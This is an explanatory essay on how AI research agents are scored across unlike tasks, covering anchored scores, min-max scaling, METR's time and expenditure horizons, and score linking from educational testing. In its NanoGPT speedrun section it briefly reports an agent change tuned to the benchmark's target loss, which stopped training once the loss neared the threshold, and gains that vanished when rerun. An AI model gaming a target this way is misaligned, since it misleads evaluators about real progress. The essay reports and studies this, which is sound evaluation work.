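B is ahead by a combined 1.025 on the other two tasks, so A leads overall only if its kernel score exceeds B's by more than that. This cannot happen when the kernel is scored on runtime, because even a kernel that took no time would score 1.25. Scores based on speedup have no such limit, and A's lead on the kernel is then larger than B's lead on the other two tasks.

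Choosing a metric means deciding how much to value further speed once a kernel is already fast. Runtime is the natural choice for someone who runs the kernel a fixed number of times, since the expert's version saves 80 ms per run and A's saves another 15 ms. Speedup is more natural for someone who wants as many runs per second as possible, since the three kernels complete 10, 50 and 200. The logarithm treats every halving of the runtime as an equal gain, which may suit a measure of research skill until kernels approach the hardware limit.

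The last two rows of the table use the same metric and the same code from both models. They differ only in the expert's reference solution, which runs the kernel in 50 ms instead of 20 ms. The slower reference raises the kernel's weight on the logarithmic scale by a factor of ln 5 / ln 2, or 2.3, which puts A ahead of B. A leads once the reference is slower than about 26 ms, and an expert could lose those 6 ms by stopping early. On plain runtime, A would lead only if the reference were slower than about 85 ms.

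Dividing by the expert's log speedup lets the reference affect the order. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper about modelling the timing of events, scores each model by the geometric mean of its ratios to a reference model, and shows that the reference cancels when two models are compared. Averaging plain log speedups has the same property. An anchored log score divides each log speedup by ln(f/h), which amounts to a weighted geometric mean whose weights depend on the anchors. Plain log speedups can't be used for the whole suite, though, because the loss has no agreed zero.

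Taking the median of the three scores instead of the mean would put B ahead in every row, 0.875 to 0.40. The median ignores A's kernel score, so the result would be the same if that kernel were a thousand times faster. Gordienko and colleagues point out that a few outlier tasks can easily dominate a mean, and the median avoids this risk.

### Starting code and human experts

Xu and colleagues anchor each task's scores to a correct but deliberately weak program and a human-written solution. They do this because the tasks' native units can't otherwise be compared, and because a continuous score rewards partial progress. Rewarding partial progress matters because most submissions fall between the two anchors.

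They use different formulas for different tasks. When the metric has natural bounds, the score is the z above, so the expert scores 1. When improvements often span factors of ten or more, as with runtime, the score is half the anchored log speedup, so the expert scores 0.5. Both scores are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Matching the expert therefore gives twice as high a score on tasks with bounded metrics as on tasks scored by log speedup.

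This makes the published figures easy to misread. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.38 on GPU kernels and 0.63 on model development, but it may be closer to the expert on kernels. On the logarithmic scale, 0.38 is 76% of the way to the expert, while 0.63 is only 63% of the way if all the model-development tasks use the linear rule. Xu and colleagues also report how often each model beats the others head to head, which depends much less on how each task is scored. GLM-5 ranks ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on this measure (0.57 against 0.53) but behind it on the anchored average (0.43 against 0.45).

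Runtime anchors are valid only for the machine they were timed on. If an evaluator keeps the anchors at 100 ms and 20 ms but moves to a machine twice as fast, Model B's kernel takes 10 ms and its anchored log speedup rises from 1 to 1.43. Timing the anchors again on the new machine brings the score back to 1, provided the new machine speeds up all three programs equally. *AIM* (2026), which uses AutoLab tasks to test a method of managing research ideas, reran both anchors on its own hardware for this reason. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) later evaluated seven models on the same 36 tasks. Before comparing its results with the original ones, a reader has to check that the anchors match.

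A human reference also reflects one person's choices. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* includes a contest problem about whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of eleven outstanding papers found support for it, but the eleventh, which had been the only reference, did not. When all eleven are references, a model scores 0.909 for agreeing with the majority and 0.091 for agreeing with the old reference. The difference comes from which valid statistical test the model chose, not from the quality of its modelling. Using several references does not solve this problem, but it does show the disagreement.

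### Published results

An evaluator who cannot afford to hire experts can use the best result in the literature as the reference. *ResearchGym* removes the new method from each of five published papers, asks the agent to invent one, and divides the agent's score by the paper's. Before using the tasks, the researchers put each method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations, so the references are attainable in their set-up.

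This division is the anchored formula with f = 0. On the invented accuracy task, it gives A a score of 0.70 and B a score of 0.90, but it also gives 0.50 to an agent that returns the starting model unchanged. It also requires a meaningful zero. One of the five tasks uses average reward in reinforcement learning, and adding a constant to the reward would change the ratio even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

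Lupidi and colleagues also use published results as the upper anchor in AIRS-Bench, but they transform the native scores before applying the formula:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

For accuracy, the best possible score is 1, so φ depends on the error rate, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999. They call this the "march of 9s". On the invented accuracy task, applying φ lowers A's score from 0.40 to 0.28 and B's from 0.80 to 0.69.

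Lupidi and colleagues report average scores on each task with and without the transformation, which shows how much depends on it:

| Task | With the logarithm | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying pairs of sentences (SICK) | 0.48, ranked 1st | 0.52, ranked 6th |
| Predicting a molecular property (QM9, R2) | 0.32, ranked 5th | 0.68, ranked 1st |
| Forecasting web traffic | 0.07, ranked 16th | 0.37, ranked 9th |

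The ranks order the 20 tasks from easiest to hardest. Web traffic is in the hardest quarter with the logarithm and in the second-easiest quarter without it. The agents' mean score across all 20 tasks is 0.21 with the logarithm and 0.33 without it, so the choice also changes how far AI agents seem to be from the human state of the art.

Part of the reason may be the lower anchor, which is the worst valid run by any agent. One very bad run can stretch the scale and inflate the other scores. If the worst error on a task is 1,000, the published best is 1 and an agent's error is 100, the agent scores 0.90 without the logarithm and 0.33 with it. The logarithm reduces the inflation, but the anchor still depends on which agents were tested, so a new agent with a worse run would raise every other agent's score.

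The upper anchor is also harder to beat on some tasks than on others, because researchers have worked harder on some problems. On a ride-sharing forecast, an agent beat the published best with an error of 1.153 against 1.185. The published result came from a general forecasting model that nobody had fine-tuned on that dataset, while the agent trained a small network on it. On SICK, researchers reached 90.5% by fine-tuning one model in a straightforward way, and the agent reached 93.1% by combining two. Both agent results count as better than the state of the art, but the published results they beat had less effort behind them than that phrase suggests.

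### Hardware limits

Software references also go out of date. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *CANN Bench*, a kernel suite for Huawei's Ascend chips, that the same kernel may be twice as fast as last quarter's reference but only 1.4 times as fast as the next one. They therefore set the upper anchor at a theoretical minimum runtime, calculated from the chip's published specifications. The baseline is still ordinary software and still needs updating, but the upper anchor stays fixed.

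Lin and colleagues made the same choice for GPUs. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives the formula for a score of this kind, where T is the kernel's runtime:

S = 1 / (1 + (T − limit) / (baseline − limit))

If z is the anchored runtime with the hardware limit as the upper anchor, this simplifies to S = 1/(2 − z). The baseline scores 0.5, the limit scores 1, and closing half the gap between them scores 0.67. A kernel slower than the baseline scores between 0 and 0.5. The kernels that Lin and colleagues' own agent produced had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap.

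Where the scale places the baseline affects how impressive a score sounds. Gao and colleagues award 20 points for a kernel that compiles, 30 for correct outputs and up to 50 for speed, with half of the speed points going to a kernel as fast as the baseline. A correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed therefore gets 75 out of 100, but it would get zero under Xu and colleagues' rule.

The physical limit is a stable anchor, but it does not measure how difficult reaching it is for people. An engineer may easily close the gap between a typical kernel and the limit on one task and find it impossible on another. This kind of anchor is also available only for kernels.

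### Other AI models as anchors

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the plain formula, without cutting scores off, to summarise tests of the Beam language model during development. The lower anchor is a model that Reflection wanted to match or beat, and the upper anchor is a stronger model that was the target at the time. As Beam improved, Reflection replaced the upper anchor with stronger models.

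According to the report, summary scores are directly comparable only when they use the same anchors. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test where the lower anchor is 40%. It scores 0.50 if the upper anchor is 80%, but 0.40 if that anchor is raised to 90%. A chart of these scores over time could show a decline even though the model stayed the same. A new anchor also changes each test's weight, so it can reorder models, as the weaker kernel reference did for A and B.

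Reflection averages test scores within each category and then averages the categories. A test in a category of ten therefore has a fifth of the weight of a test in a category of two. Each test's anchors also affect its weight.

Min-max scaling scores the best model on each task as 1 and the worst as 0, so both anchors come from the models under test. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses it to compare ten open-weight models on four Kaggle competitions, each with three time limits. Pinchuk notes that the scores are relative because they depend on the range of results in each setting.

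That dependence lets an added model reorder the others. With only A and B in the comparison, A gets 1 for its kernel and 0 on the other tasks, so B leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Now add Model C, with a 20 ms kernel, a loss of 5.8 nats and an accuracy of 8%:

| | Kernel | Loss | Accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.85** |
| Model B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Model C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

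Adding C moves A into first place, even though C is no better than A or B on any measure. C's loss and accuracy are so poor that they widen the ranges of those two scales, which makes A's deficits look small. The kernel scale doesn't change, because C only ties with B there.

Real results have the same features. On a TML-bench task about bank customers, the best model scored 0.928 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and one model scored 0.813. With 0.813 as the lower anchor, a model at 0.920 gets a scaled score of 0.93. If the evaluator had left out the weak models and 0.920 had been the lowest score, the same result would have scaled to 0. On another task, many models' errors were within a few ten-thousandths of the best, 0.0562. Min-max scaling spreads such a cluster over the whole range from 0 to 1 unless some model falls far behind.

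Pinchuk also scales each time limit separately and keeps a model's best scaled score. The best result on the bank task within 240 seconds was 0.9267, which scores 1.0. A model that reached 0.9275 in 1,200 seconds would score below 1.0, because another model reached 0.928 in that time.

An evaluator can keep this method's convenience and remove its instability by fixing the anchors. *InnoGym* (2025), a suite of 18 tasks, uses the best and worst known scores from public leaderboards as constants and applies a logarithmic scale. New entries can then be scored without changing anyone else's score. The weights still depend on who entered the original competitions, and a single very bad entry can still set the bottom of the scale.

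### Noise in the anchors

The anchors are measurements too. If the upper anchor is wrong by an amount e, every model's score on that task gets multiplied by

(h − f) / (h − f + e)

Suppose the expert's 80% on the accuracy task came from a test with 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4 points. If the expert's true accuracy is 76%, Model B should score 0.89 rather than 0.80, and if it is 84%, B should score 0.73. Running the models more often does not help, because the same error affects all their scores. A 4-point error distorts scores much more when the gap between the baseline and the expert is 5 points than when it is 40.

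Using extreme results as anchors makes this worse. In TML-bench, GLM 4.7 Flash had a median error of 0.108 on a forecasting task, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. If that median were the lower anchor and the best model's error of 0.065 were the upper one, a model with an error of 0.068 would score 0.94. With a lower anchor of 0.070, the same model would score about 0.47.

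*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) discusses how to choose anchors for the same formula in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Random guessing gives a natural lower anchor, but the upper one is harder to determine. The paper therefore resamples the results many times and uses the highest and lowest scores as anchors. These extremes tend to move apart as the number of resamples grows, so the scale depends partly on how many are drawn.

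Xu and colleagues run each reference repeatedly and reject or revise the task if its results vary too much. Reflection calculates confidence intervals from 10,000 resamples of its test tasks but holds the anchors fixed, and states that the intervals leave out uncertainty in the anchors. Holding the anchors fixed is reasonable for comparing two models on a given scale, because the scale is then a convention, but it is not enough to support a claim that a model has reached human level, which depends on where human level really is.

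### The case for anchors

Despite these problems, anchored scores are popular because they are practical. Anyone with the native scores and the anchors can recompute the index by hand and see which task caused a change. Adding a task requires two reference results rather than a large group of human test-takers or a long list of models. Evaluators can also score one model without testing any others, which is impossible with ranks or min-max scaling.

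A score of 1 on a single task means the model did as well as the reference, but an average of 1 or more doesn't mean it did so on every task. Model A averages 1.80 on the speedup version even though it covers less than half the distance to the expert on two of its three tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model matches experts on every task has to look at the separate scores.

Evaluators can also fix the anchors, the metric and the transformation before testing any models. The choices remain partly arbitrary, but nobody can pick the version that favours a particular model, and adding later models cannot change the order of earlier ones. When a reference solution becomes outdated, the evaluator can keep the old scale for comparisons over time and publish a second one with new anchors.

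How much the choice matters varies from suite to suite. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026) compares programs for solving optimisation problems against stored reference solutions. When the researchers updated these with improvements found during testing, 54 of 212 reference values changed and every program's overall score got worse, but none of the 60 untied pairwise orderings reversed. This is encouraging, although those tasks are far more alike than a kernel and a language model are, so changing the references had less room to shift the weights between unlike tasks. A mixed suite needs its own check, and the simplest is to recompute the ranking with other reasonable metrics and anchors. For A and B, that check would show that the result depends almost entirely on how the evaluator values a very fast kernel.

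Even with well-chosen anchors, a score of 0.5 does not mean half of an expert's work. The expert may have made the first half of the improvement in an hour and needed a week for the rest. Finding out requires a record of how human results improve with time, which the two anchors don't provide.

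## Human time and money as the common unit

Suppose someone recorded an expert's best result after every hour of work on a task. An evaluator could look up how long the expert took to reach any given score, and replace the score with that number of hours. If the expert needed eight hours for each of the three reference solutions, the records for models A and B might look like this:

| Task | Model A | Expert's time to match it | Model B | Expert's time to match it |
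|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel runtime | 5 ms | 40 hours | 20 ms | 8 hours |
| Validation loss | 3.8 nats | 1 hour | 3.3 nats | 6 hours |
| Test accuracy | 56% | 2 hours | 72% | 4 hours |

The hours stay the same whichever metric the evaluator prefers. Write s_H(t) for the expert's result after t hours and s for the model's result. The human-equivalent time is the t at which the two are equal, or s_H⁻¹(s). Replacing loss with perplexity, or runtime with speedup, applies some function g to both sides, and

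g(s_H(t)) = g(s) exactly when s_H(t) = s

as long as g always increases or always decreases. The choice between runtime and speedup, which decided the order of A and B under anchored scoring, therefore drops out. It comes back slightly if the record averages several experts, since their average loss and their average perplexity can point to different hours.

Hours also have a true zero and are the same unit on every task, so both the arithmetic and the geometric mean are meaningful. The two means still rank A and B differently. A has the higher arithmetic mean (14.3 hours to B's 6), but B has the higher geometric mean (5.8 hours to A's 4.3). A would lead on the geometric mean only if the expert needed more than 96 hours to write a 5 ms kernel. An evaluator could check this by paying the expert to keep working, whereas no experiment can determine whether runtime or speedup is the right metric.

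### METR's time horizon

A full record of human progress is expensive to collect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduces a scale that needs only one human completion time per task. The scale measures how long a task can take people before a model fails at it half the time.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" begins with 170 tasks in software and research. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of file names, take people a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write GPU kernels that make a program for testing stock trades 30 times faster. Seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a suite of machine-learning research problems. Their native scores include the logarithm of a runtime, the logarithm of (loss − 1.5) and the percentage of programming problems solved.

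Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 of these attempts, called baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without a usable baseline, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

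Next they turned every score into a pass or a fail. On most tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark was the target that human testers also had to reach. On RE-Bench, people instead worked for a fixed eight hours, so those tasks count as eight hours long, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. After this conversion, the guess about the loss floor matters little, because subtracting 1.5 nats or 2.0 hardly changes whether a model did better than the human average.

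Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of passing a task of length t, and the fit finds h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55. A model with a two-hour horizon would pass 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

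Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can be trusted with tasks that take humans two hours. It also does not measure how long the model itself takes.

Each model is fitted separately, so testing Model C cannot change the horizons of A and B. With min-max scaling or the Borda count, adding Model C can change the scores of A and B.

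GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that by March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the suite had so few long tasks that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

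METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A model can finish some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

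### Keeping the whole score

Turning scores into passes and fails discards much of what the evaluator measured. With the expert's eight-hour result as the pass mark, models A and B each pass the kernel task and fail the other two, so they tie. A gets no credit for a kernel four times faster than it needed to pass, and B gets none for coming within 0.1 nats of the expert's loss.

The same happened on RE-Bench, where GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed 0% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% and o3 passed 40%. Two models at 0% may have produced quite different work. Kwa and colleagues tried fitting the curve to average scores instead, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours. They thought this used more of the information from the eight-hour tasks but overstated recent models' horizons, because averaging 0.5 on a task is usually easier than matching a human half the time.

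METR researchers have since described a continuous time horizon that avoids this problem. The evaluator gives the agent a budget x, measures its score s_A(x), and reads off the human time that produces the same score:

human-equivalent time = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

When each run is scored by the hours of human work it matches, even runs far from the pass mark add information. Suppose one model's typical result on an eight-hour task matches two hours of human work, another's matches four, and each model's runs have a standard deviation of one doubling. The first model would pass 2% of the time and the second 16%. To separate them by two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 34 runs of each model with pass-fail scoring, but only 8 with continuous scoring.

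The continuous version requires a curve of human scores over time, which takes many more measurements than a single pass mark. It also adds little when human progress comes in jumps. If experts make no progress for 20 hours and then solve the whole problem, there are no intermediate scores to look up.

### Where the cost curves cross

Human-equivalent time depends on the agent's budget, and an agent that needs $50,000 to match a day of human work is poor value. In July 2026, METR researchers proposed the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent's improvement is at least as good as that of human experts given the same budget. The budget includes wages, model fees and the cost of running experiments.

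A finite horizon requires the agent's curve to start above the human one and flatten sooner, a pattern earlier comparisons had found. The researchers suggest this happens because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly repeats the first run's improvements, while people go on to find others.

They tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 nats as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

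To estimate what people's progress had cost, the researchers interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors remembered spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. Its estimates for the six records were 37% too low in total, so the researchers scaled up its estimates for every record, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500. They left out GPU costs because the contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

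The $2,500 figure is rough. One contributor recalled spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for a record that Opus 4.6 estimated had taken about 7. The figure also omits the work of outside researchers whose papers the contributors used. But the cost of a 1% gain stayed fairly steady as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which supports drawing the human curve as a straight line over that range.

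Six models, run as agents, started from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for experiments. The experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The researchers chose a late record because models that started from record 12 had prior knowledge of some later improvements. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements".

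At first, every model seemed to make progress. Picking the fastest of hundreds of timed versions favors lucky timings, so the researchers reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept one of about 1%.

The expenditure horizons were therefore $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models. Opus 4.8 had the longest, equivalent to 22 hours of human labour. For comparison, the researchers estimate that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun.

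Even the confirmed gains may overstate the agents' usefulness. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change was tuned to the speedrun's target loss: it stopped training part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of that target. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data.

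The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The researchers conclude that the models stay in roughly the same order, although GPT-5.5 leads in the top row. Opus 4.8's horizon, however, varies by a factor of 120. If human labour is cheap, the human curve overtakes the agent's while the agent is still finding its first improvements. If labour is expensive, the curves cross after the agent has stopped improving, so the horizon equals the agent's total gain multiplied by the human cost per 1% gain. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 spending limit for a run, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found no further improvements.

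For this task, the confirmed gain of 1.5% is better established than any dollar figure. Dollar figures are still useful for comparing the speedrun with tasks measured in other units. The METR researchers defend the measure on similar grounds, as a principled way to reduce a whole cost curve to one number.

### Whose hours count

Two skilled people can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real problems from METR's code and compared their times with those of the employees who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes.

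The three models in the test never completed that task in about 30 runs, although judging by the maintainer's time, it would be easy for a model with a half-hour horizon. Across the problems, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better. A two-hour horizon may therefore represent two hours of work for a capable newcomer, but only 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project.

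Overestimating every human time by the same factor would lengthen every horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that vary with task length are more serious because they can change the doubling time. For SWE-bench Verified, a suite of bug fixes from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues had only annotators' guesses of how long each fix would take. Four fixes that annotators had put at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the guesses for longer fixes were about right. Underestimating the times for easy tasks shortens the horizons of weak models and makes progress look faster. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year.

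Task lengths are also biased because they use only successful attempts, and on the longer suites only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If one person in four finishes a task in two hours and the rest fail, it counts as a two-hour task. Including the failures is also difficult, because the contractors' pay encouraged them to give up early and move on. When Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon method to the people themselves, they got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although the testers could spend up to eight hours on a task. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, outperformed the people whose times set the scale, but Kwa and colleagues considered the human figure artificially low. When METR later estimated horizons on OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, it lengthened all the human times by dividing them by the human success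 rate of 72%.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Treat human times as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
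| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to just over four months of progress. That hardly affects a long-run trend, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a model has reached a particular time horizon, such as 40 hours.

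ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they really are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

### Does an hour mean the same on every task?

When estimating how much labour a model can replace, an hour of a contractor's time is worth the same on a kernel as on a training run, provided the wage is the same. Hours can measure a model's ability only if longer tasks are also harder for models, and each doubling of length should add about the same amount of difficulty.

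Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a curve rather than a straight line to the relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty barely rose with human time for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to linear on the logarithmic scale that METR uses. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

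Part of the reason may be overhead. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time is a poor measure of how hard the task itself is.

Tasks of the same length also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features of real work, such as a limited resource or an unfamiliar situation. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which again suggests that the estimated rate of improvement is more reliable than the estimate of ability at any one time.

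Across subjects the differences are larger. METR estimated horizons on nine other benchmarks from published scores, using models available up to 2025:

| Domain | Frontier horizon or success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
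| Tesla's self-driving software | Calculated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Over 50% success on hour-long videos | No meaningful horizon |

Video questions have no meaningful horizon because the length of a video barely predicts whether a model answers correctly. A longer video does not necessarily take more steps to understand, and a person can skip through it. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant correlation with how much the client paid, so the price of a job is a poor substitute for the measured cost of doing it.

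In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that these failures are part of a deeper problem. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, require an interval scale. Lewis holds that no measure of AI capability provides one, because each measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. Equal steps in the measure may therefore be unequal steps in capability.

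METR claims less for the scale than Lewis demands. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the human testers, and that they trust the trend more than any single model's figure. If doubling a task's length changes the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28 for most models, METR considers a time horizon meaningless on that benchmark and recommends reporting something simpler, such as the percentage score. This minimum standard deals with benchmarks where human time doesn't predict failure, but it doesn't establish that equal multiples of time are equal steps in ability. Fithian's flat stretch is evidence that they are not always equal.

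Hours on test tasks may not predict hours at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into hours. But METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because they are cheap to run and score and developers can train models on similar tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation might take a person as long as writing a difficult kernel, so one horizon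 cannot describe a model's ability at both.

### When there is no human result to match

If no expert has ever written a 5 ms kernel, the evaluator can't give Model A an exact human-equivalent time and can say only that it exceeds the longest time anyone tried. METR has often filled such gaps with estimates, and Cotra notes that its times for long tasks are guessed more often than its times for short ones. Measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist labour, even if every attempt succeeded.

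An agent may also beat people at every budget, in which case the two cost curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Similarly, a time horizon becomes infinite if a model passes at least half of all tasks, however long they are. Kwa and colleagues point out that such a model could finish what people can finish but would not be arbitrarily capable. The problem is now a realistic one, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

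METR's survey of capability metrics lists several ways to compare a human cost curve with an AI agent's, some of which stay useful longer than others. In a hypothetical example, people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500 they spend, and an agent that spends x dollars improves it by 2x/(x + 1,000) per cent.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost of what the agent achieves with $1,000 | s_H⁻¹(s_A(1,000)) | $2,500 |
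| Expenditure horizon | Budget at which the curves cross | $4,000 |
| Largest saving from using the agent | Maximum of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | About $1,530 |
| Relative cost of a 1% gain | Human cost ÷ agent cost | 2.5 |

A better agent might gain 1% for every $1,000, without limit. It would have no expenditure horizon, and the saving would grow forever, but its relative cost would still be 2.5. That ratio is the same for any target because one curve is a stretched copy of the other. The original agent's relative cost depends on the target, falling from 3.75 for a gain of 0.5% to 1 for a gain of 1.6%.

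Relative cost can still be measured only for targets that people can reach. For harder targets, the survey offers only measures of the agent alone, such as its score at a fixed budget, the cost of reaching a fixed score, or the gain from doubling its spending. An evaluator can use these to compare agents on one kernel, but a score at a fixed budget is still measured in milliseconds for that kernel and in nats for a language model, so it doesn't put the two tasks on a common scale.

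## What educational testing requires before two scores are interchangeable

The time a person needs to match a result cannot place that result on a common scale if no person has ever matched it. Educational testers link scores through the people who take the tests, so they need no outside unit such as time. If the same students take two tests, a tester can match the score higher than 70% of the students' scores on one test to the score higher than 70% on the other. An evaluator could run the same AI models on two research tasks and match a speedup on one to an accuracy on the other in this way, without any human results.

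It is always possible to calculate a conversion between scores on two tests, even when the converted scores mean nothing. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a US National Research Council report on linking American school tests, gives the extreme example of a formula that converts reading scores into mathematics scores. Nobody could interpret the result, because skill in reading doesn't explain performance in mathematics. Much of the theory of linking is about which links support which uses.

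### Kinds of link

Mislevy (1992) and Linn (1993) tried to bring order to the terms, and the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) builds on their work. Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, later grouped the methods into predicting, aligning scales and equating. Four kinds of link matter most here:

| Link | What the two tests have in common | Example | What the link allows |
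|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Content, difficulty, reliability and conditions | Two forms of the SAT, a US college admissions test | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | The subject, but not the length or difficulty | A short screening test and the full test | Comparing scores that have different margins of error |
| Concordance | Similar content and purpose | The SAT and its rival, the ACT | Finding comparable scores for one group |
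| Prediction | Only that some people took both | A practice test and the SAT a year later | Forecasting a score, with a margin of error |

Prediction is the kind of score linking most easily mistaken for equating. It uses regression, which pulls predicted scores towards the average. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, a student who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first is predicted to score 1 standard deviation above average on the second. Using that predicted score to predict the first score gives 0.5 standard deviations above average, not 2. A table of predictions therefore can't show which scores are equivalent. Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* reports that psychologists were already making this objection in 1922.

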